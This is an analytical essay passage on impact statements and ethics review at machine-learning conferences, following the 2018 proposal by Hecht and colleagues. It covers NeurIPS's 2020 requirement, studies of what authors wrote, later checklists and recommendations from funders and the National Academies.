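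Supporters see changing what people build as one of the main reasons for the rule. Hecht and colleagues expected it to give researchers an incentive to "change the technologies they create". In their example, a crowdwork researcher would ideally redesign her system to reduce the problem of low pay and make sure it remained useful when workers earned more. Prunkl and colleagues also listed changes in research direction as a possible benefit of impact statements. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), which cites the 2018 proposal, goes further, arguing that researchers have an ethical duty not to conduct or publish some kinds of research because the damage may be impossible to "patch" afterwards.

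Some researchers already drop projects without a rule. Three of the 20 whom Do and colleagues interviewed had dropped a project or an idea because of unintended consequences. One described an adviser who turned down an idea at the start of the student's doctorate because it could have "some negative use cases". Nearly every useful technology has some negative use, so an adviser who applied that test consistently would approve very little, though a supporter of the rule could call this decision good supervision. Whether deterrence does good depends on which projects people give up, and the interviews are not enough to determine that.

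Another participant thought researchers had to get "really worked up" before they considered the consequences of their work, because academia imposed no consequences on them. This is the strongest argument for the careers passage, since a required paragraph is unlikely to change the plans of someone who gains jobs and grants by ignoring it. A funder could address the same problem with less danger to individuals, because it judges a particular project and can explain its decision to the applicant.

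### The risk of disclosing harm

Hullman argued in 2020 that, under the NeurIPS rule, an author who knew of a hidden risk might be slightly safer keeping quiet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing the risk unaided and a 50% chance of flagging it after reading about it, and that ethics reviewers reject a third of flagged papers. Disclosing the risk then raises the author's chance of rejection on ethical grounds from 3% to 17%. Disclosure would be no riskier than silence only if ethics reviewers rejected no more than one in 15 of the flagged papers that had disclosed the risk. They might well be more lenient towards an author who had been open and proposed a remedy, but NeurIPS had not promised this.

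The 2018 proposal gave authors less reason to hide harms from reviewers, but its passage on careers partly undid this. An author who described serious harms in paper after paper would still get the papers published, but would also give a hiring committee evidence of anti-social research. Grant applicants had a more immediate reason to stay silent, because they could lose the funding if they admitted that their work would do net harm.

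Hullman did not test her argument, but research on the related subject of disclosing limitations supports it. Many participants in the study by Smith and colleagues worried that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. Smith and colleagues also cite work in biomedicine, where researchers believed that beyond some point greater openness reduced the chance of acceptance, "perhaps even to zero". Their own participants were volunteers and may have been more willing than most to discuss limitations, so other researchers could be more reluctant. However, limitations cast doubt on a paper's scientific claims, which reviewers have always judged. Authors may be less afraid to admit a harm to society if they think reviewers will ignore it.

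Employers can add to the pressure. Prunkl and colleagues noted that companies may want to play down risks to protect their business or avoid legal liability, and suggested that the field look for ways to reduce the legal and reputational damage that candour can cause. They also proposed prizes for good statements. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, recommended that research leaders commend staff who identify negative consequences. Such praise would help authors who mainly fear their employer, but it would not protect their papers from a conference's ethics reviewers.

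ICML tried to make it riskier for authors to stay silent about possible harms. It warned authors who were considering its ready-made sentence that the statement would "be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". An author who had claimed to see nothing worth discussing might then look careless or dishonest. But the warning works only if somebody flags the paper, so an author confident that no reviewer would notice a risk could still leave it out.

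## What happened when conferences tried impact statements

When NeurIPS introduced impact statements in 2020, it referred authors to the 2018 proposal. Hullman quotes the conference as recommending the white paper and blog post by Hecht and colleagues for "additional motivation and general guidance". NeurIPS also recommended a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and an earlier paper whose statement could serve as an example. That year, Quartz reported that Hecht had "helped lay the groundwork" for such requirements. He later joined a NeurIPS workshop panel, *Ethical oversight in the peer review process* (2020), which discussed whether the requirements were effective.

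The organisers therefore knew of the proposal and thought it useful to authors, but they might have introduced a rule without it. They gave their field's growing effect on society as the reason, and thought this effect obliged researchers to consider misuse and failure as well as benefits.

### How the NeurIPS rule differed from the proposal

The 2018 proposal would have let reviewers reject a paper for leaving out a harm but not for describing one. NeurIPS's rules were nearly the reverse. It promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact statement, but its *Call For Papers* (2020) said it might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if the paper's data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was injury. Liu and colleagues later wrote that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, which contradicts the call.

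NeurIPS also set a much lower standard of evidence. It offered authors two sentences to complete, one each for a positive and a negative effect, and did not ask for the outside sources that Hecht and colleagues wanted. It also excused theoretical and very general work, whereas Hecht and colleagues expected even designers of storage hardware to consider privacy.

Littman, speaking for NeurIPS in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said norms for the statements were not yet well established and would take shape over the next several conferences. But NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year.

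### Four rejections

According to the programme chairs' figures, which Hullman quotes, about 9% of submissions had no statement and most of the others had one of about 100 words. NeurIPS (2020) gives the total as 9,467 submissions, so roughly 850 had none. The chairs did not reject any papers for this, but authors had to add a statement if their paper was accepted.

The conference also recruited 22 ethics reviewers. They saw only papers that had strong technical reviews and that an ordinary reviewer had flagged. Thirteen papers met both conditions. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. These figures do not cover the other two.

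NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds, about 0.04% of all submissions and 0.05% of the 8,186 that Synced (2020) reports it sent to reviewers. Both figures understate how often ethics review kept a paper from being published, because most submissions would have failed on technical grounds anyway. A fairer comparison is with the 1,898 accepted papers, but even then NeurIPS rejected only about one paper on ethical grounds for every 475 it published.

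The conditional acceptances are more relevant to the 2018 proposal. Some of those authors had to revise their impact statements thoroughly to discuss risks, and ways to reduce them, more clearly. Others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. A weak statement could therefore delay acceptance, but only if a reviewer had flagged the paper.

### What authors wrote

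Two groups of researchers analysed the published statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put the papers in random order and grouped the statements' contents by theme, stopping after 300 statements because new ones added little. One of the three coded the statements, and all three met regularly to check the categories. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, covered all 1,898 papers but relied mostly on counting words and sentences. Neither group studied rejected papers, whose authors may have written worse statements.

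Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. Both exceed the chairs' figure of 100 words, perhaps because successful authors wrote more to begin with or expanded their statements before publication. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was for OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, which won one of the conference's best paper awards. Its authors discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of them had worked mainly on those questions, which few teams had the resources to do.

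About 10% of authors effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The true share is between about 7% and 11%, depending on how the ambiguous statements are counted. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. Three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they could opt out.

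Nanayakkara and colleagues found that efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements. Authors often presented it as a benefit without saying who would gain. Bias appeared in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 6% mentioned effects on employment or productivity at work, although job losses had been prominent among the proposal's examples. Some NeurIPS papers may have had no foreseeable effect on jobs, so the low figure does not prove that authors overlooked such effects, but it suggests that they were more willing to discuss harms their field already studied as technical problems.

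About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, although many referred only to a broad area such as healthcare. Fewer, 21%, suggested how to use AI more safely or effectively. Hecht and colleagues had hoped that written accounts of harm would prompt further research and policy, but only 24% of statements indicated who might be responsible for acting on a recommendation, whether researchers, companies or policymakers.

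Authors also tended to emphasise benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues found synonyms of "positive" in 90% of statements and of "negative" in 80%. The gap was wider between "strength" (60%) and "limitation" (37%). They call the method crude because an author can describe a benefit or a danger without using any of these words. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read the statements in context, also found that some authors discussed only benefits, or added a brief caveat at the end.

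### Was boilerplate better than silence?

Nanayakkara and colleagues offer some support for Hecht and colleagues' prediction that even boilerplate would help. They cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found open discussion of benefits or harms to society "extremely rare" in influential machine learning papers. Such discussion was common in the 2020 statements. The comparison is uncontrolled, because influential papers differ from a random sample of one year's conference papers, and NeurIPS had directly asked its authors about societal impact. Still, the difference is large enough that the requirement probably did put more harms on record.

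Boilerplate statements vary in how useful they are to readers. One team warned that any method of reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, might have military uses, and added, "Our work is no exception." The warning names a harm, so it meets Hecht and colleagues' low standard, but it would fit thousands of other papers. Another team asserted that their research put nobody at a disadvantage. That is arguably worse than saying nothing, because it reassures readers without evidence.

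A few statements were much closer to what the proposal had called for. One team had built a method for planning health workers' contact with patients. They noted that because it could manage thousands of cases at once, it might encourage health services to replace workers with automated calls and texts. This is nearly the same as the proposal's home-care example, and the team wrote it voluntarily even though they had something to lose by doing so. Another team warned that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen health gaps.

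Ashurst and colleagues thought that even thin statements were useful in aggregate, because they show which problems researchers recognise and, by omission, which they neglect. But they also thought the many very short statements could make ethics look trivial. Hullman was more critical in her 2024 post, describing many statements as fairly vacuous, with mentions of privacy or fairness but little engagement with existing research on them.

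The prediction therefore seems right about most of the impact statements, but wrong about the authors who opted out or denied any harm. Hecht and colleagues also hoped that the rule would lead to better technology, but counting themes in the statements cannot show whether it did.

### From a statement to a checklist

The 2021 chairs concluded from an author survey and workshop discussions that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the separate statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to make room for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for more results instead.

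The checklist asked specifically about negative effects, so it left authors less opportunity than the statement had to promote their work. It also included examples of possible harms and suggested ways to think about the people affected. But authors could answer "no", and by 2023 the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", which gave them another way to avoid discussing harms.

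NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in the same year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as educational, and the conference sent all flagged papers to ethics reviewers, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. The conference rejected one paper from its main track on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which it eventually published. The rise from 13 papers to 265 mostly reflects the wider rule for sending papers to ethics review, and is little evidence of whether research had become more harmful.

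The same report contains the best evidence on whether ordinary reviewers can do this job consistently. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. That is more than chance would produce, but most papers flagged by one committee were not flagged by the other.

When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they also disagreed over whether it raised an ethical issue in about a quarter of cases, and in about a third they agreed that it raised none. The organisers later searched submissions for the names of retracted datasets and for work on faces, voices and surveillance, and found papers that reviewers had missed. Reviewers under the 2018 proposal would also have had to notice which papers had something to disclose, and this experiment suggests that what they noticed would have depended a good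 deal on who they were.

ICML kept the separate section that NeurIPS had abandoned. By early 2024 it required an impact statement at the end of every paper and offered a ready-made sentence for authors who had little to say. That sentence makes a weaker claim than NeurIPS's stock sentence of 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence for society, but it is no more informative.

### The rules that followed

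The two conferences still take different approaches. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML limits the main paper to eight pages but sets no page limit for the impact statement. The NeurIPS main track handbook for 2026 includes a Code of Ethics that covers effects on society and the environment and informs the submission checklist. In one 2026 track, NeurIPS lets authors put a broader impact statement in an appendix, which saves space in the paper but makes people less likely to read the statement.

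Conferences on language processing moved early towards ethics review. Quartz reported in 2020 that EMNLP, one of the largest, would begin rejecting papers on ethical grounds. The ethics committee chairs of NAACL 2021, another such conference, hoped that reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effects on society as routinely as its clarity.

Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) describe more recent rules in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a white paper for the Computing Research Association. One example is a checklist at ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences. The checklist covers where data came from, whether people consented to its use and whether an ethics board approved its collection. These items mostly concern how a study was conducted, which is easier to check than its later effects.

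In 2023, FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, required authors to disclose their funding in detail, but only in the final version of an accepted paper. This protects anonymous review but keeps reviewers from knowing who funded the work.

The rule most like the 2018 proposal comes from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It required every submission to its 2025 conference to include a section on ethical considerations. Authors had to consider harms that doing or publishing the research might cause, and explain how they had reduced the risks. The conference could reject a paper that failed to do this, whatever its scientific value. Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to have the same power over papers that neglected harms, though their proposal did not require papers to include remedies.

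USENIX may not have taken the idea from them. Security researchers routinely find flaws in products that people are using, so they already had to decide whom to warn and when to publish. They could also do something about the harm before publication, which researchers who develop general methods often can't.

### Is submission too late?

An impact statement cannot change a project that is already finished. Nanayakkara and colleagues judged, from the way the statements described impacts after the fact, that most authors had written them near the end of their projects. They did so partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. Hecht advised authors that year to start the statement early, while they could still adapt the project.

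In *Ethics in Review*, written for a publication of SIGCHI, the ACM's group on human-computer interaction, Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2025) argue that research ethics should begin long before anyone prepares a manuscript and should guide study design, data collection and analysis. This is a good argument against relying on peer review alone, but a weaker one against the 2018 proposal, which also covered grant applications and set its strictest standard for them.

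Hecht repeated that part of the proposal to Quartz in 2020, calling for a section on potential harms in funding applications. He also thought that researchers who had to publish the negative effects of their work "over and over again" would start to make different decisions. On this view, a statement can influence a researcher's next paper even though it comes too late to change the current one. That is plausible for someone who plans to stay in the same field for years, but less so for a student who writes one paper and leaves.

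Universities and companies have since experimented with review at the funding stage. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) cites two examples of oversight of research proposals: the Ethics and Society Review board at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and an ethics review programme at Microsoft Research. The advantage is that researchers can still change the plan, add a specialist to the team or budget for work with the people affected.

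The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that all sponsors of computing research require applicants to address ethical and social considerations, and that qualified reviewers evaluate those considerations. They advised against a separate ethics section because it would make ethics look like an addition to the real work. Hecht and colleagues had suggested a separate section for papers, which would make the discussion easier to find. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 often had to read whole papers to find out whether authors had discussed a problem.

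The National Academies also wanted funded researchers to report ethical problems as they arose. The Academies recognised that a young researcher might lose future funding by being candid, and asked sponsors to respond with guidance instead of judgement. They recommended that conferences assess how well each paper addresses its effects on society, which is very close to the 2018 proposal. They went further in one respect, recommending procedures for withdrawing published papers in which those effects had clearly received too little attention.

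Cranor and colleagues built on the National Academies' report two years later. They recommended that conferences send flagged papers to a separate ethics committee with members from several disciplines, and publish the number of reviews and their broad outcomes. Hecht and colleagues had wanted anti-social research to count against a person's career. Cranor and colleagues instead asked promotion committees to reward researchers for being careful, pointing out that such researchers may publish fewer papers. Rewarding care is easier to defend, because a committee can credit documented precautions without deciding whose research is anti-social.

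The similarities make it easy to overstate the proposal's influence. NeurIPS linked to it. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite it and write that the 2020 requirement "mirrored" its call. Cranor and colleagues do not cite it. The National Academies refer readers to the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues and to NeurIPS's report on its 2021 ethics review, so the proposal may have influenced them indirectly. By 2022, though, many people in computing had reached similar views through scandals and their own experience.

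### Did the requirement change research?

Neither study of the 2020 statements measured whether researchers went on to choose different projects. Nanayakkara and colleagues said it was too soon to tell, and suggested interviewing authors and following the statements over several years. The studies also didn't compare similar papers written with and without the requirement. The closest available comparison is with Birhane and colleagues' findings, but it covers only what authors wrote and doesn't show whether they built different things.

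The National Academies acknowledged in 2022 that there was "little if any empirical data" on whether the measures they recommended worked, and asked sponsors to evaluate any new requirements after about five years, roughly one grant cycle. A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post asked what the statements had achieved beyond adding boilerplate to papers, and suggested assuming that they had no effect until somebody showed otherwise. The commenter proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether their impacts looked any worse.

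The random assignment is a good idea, but a year is probably too short, and few individual papers have measurable effects on society. It would be better to track researchers' next projects, since Hecht expected the statements to work by changing people's decisions. A conference would have to assign whole research groups, because a student excused from writing a statement might still hear about the harms from a colleague who had to write one. NeurIPS could have run such a trial in 2020. Comparing its papers before and after the switch to a checklist is harder, as Ashurst and colleagues warned, because authors no longer have to discuss harms in a section that researchers can easily find.
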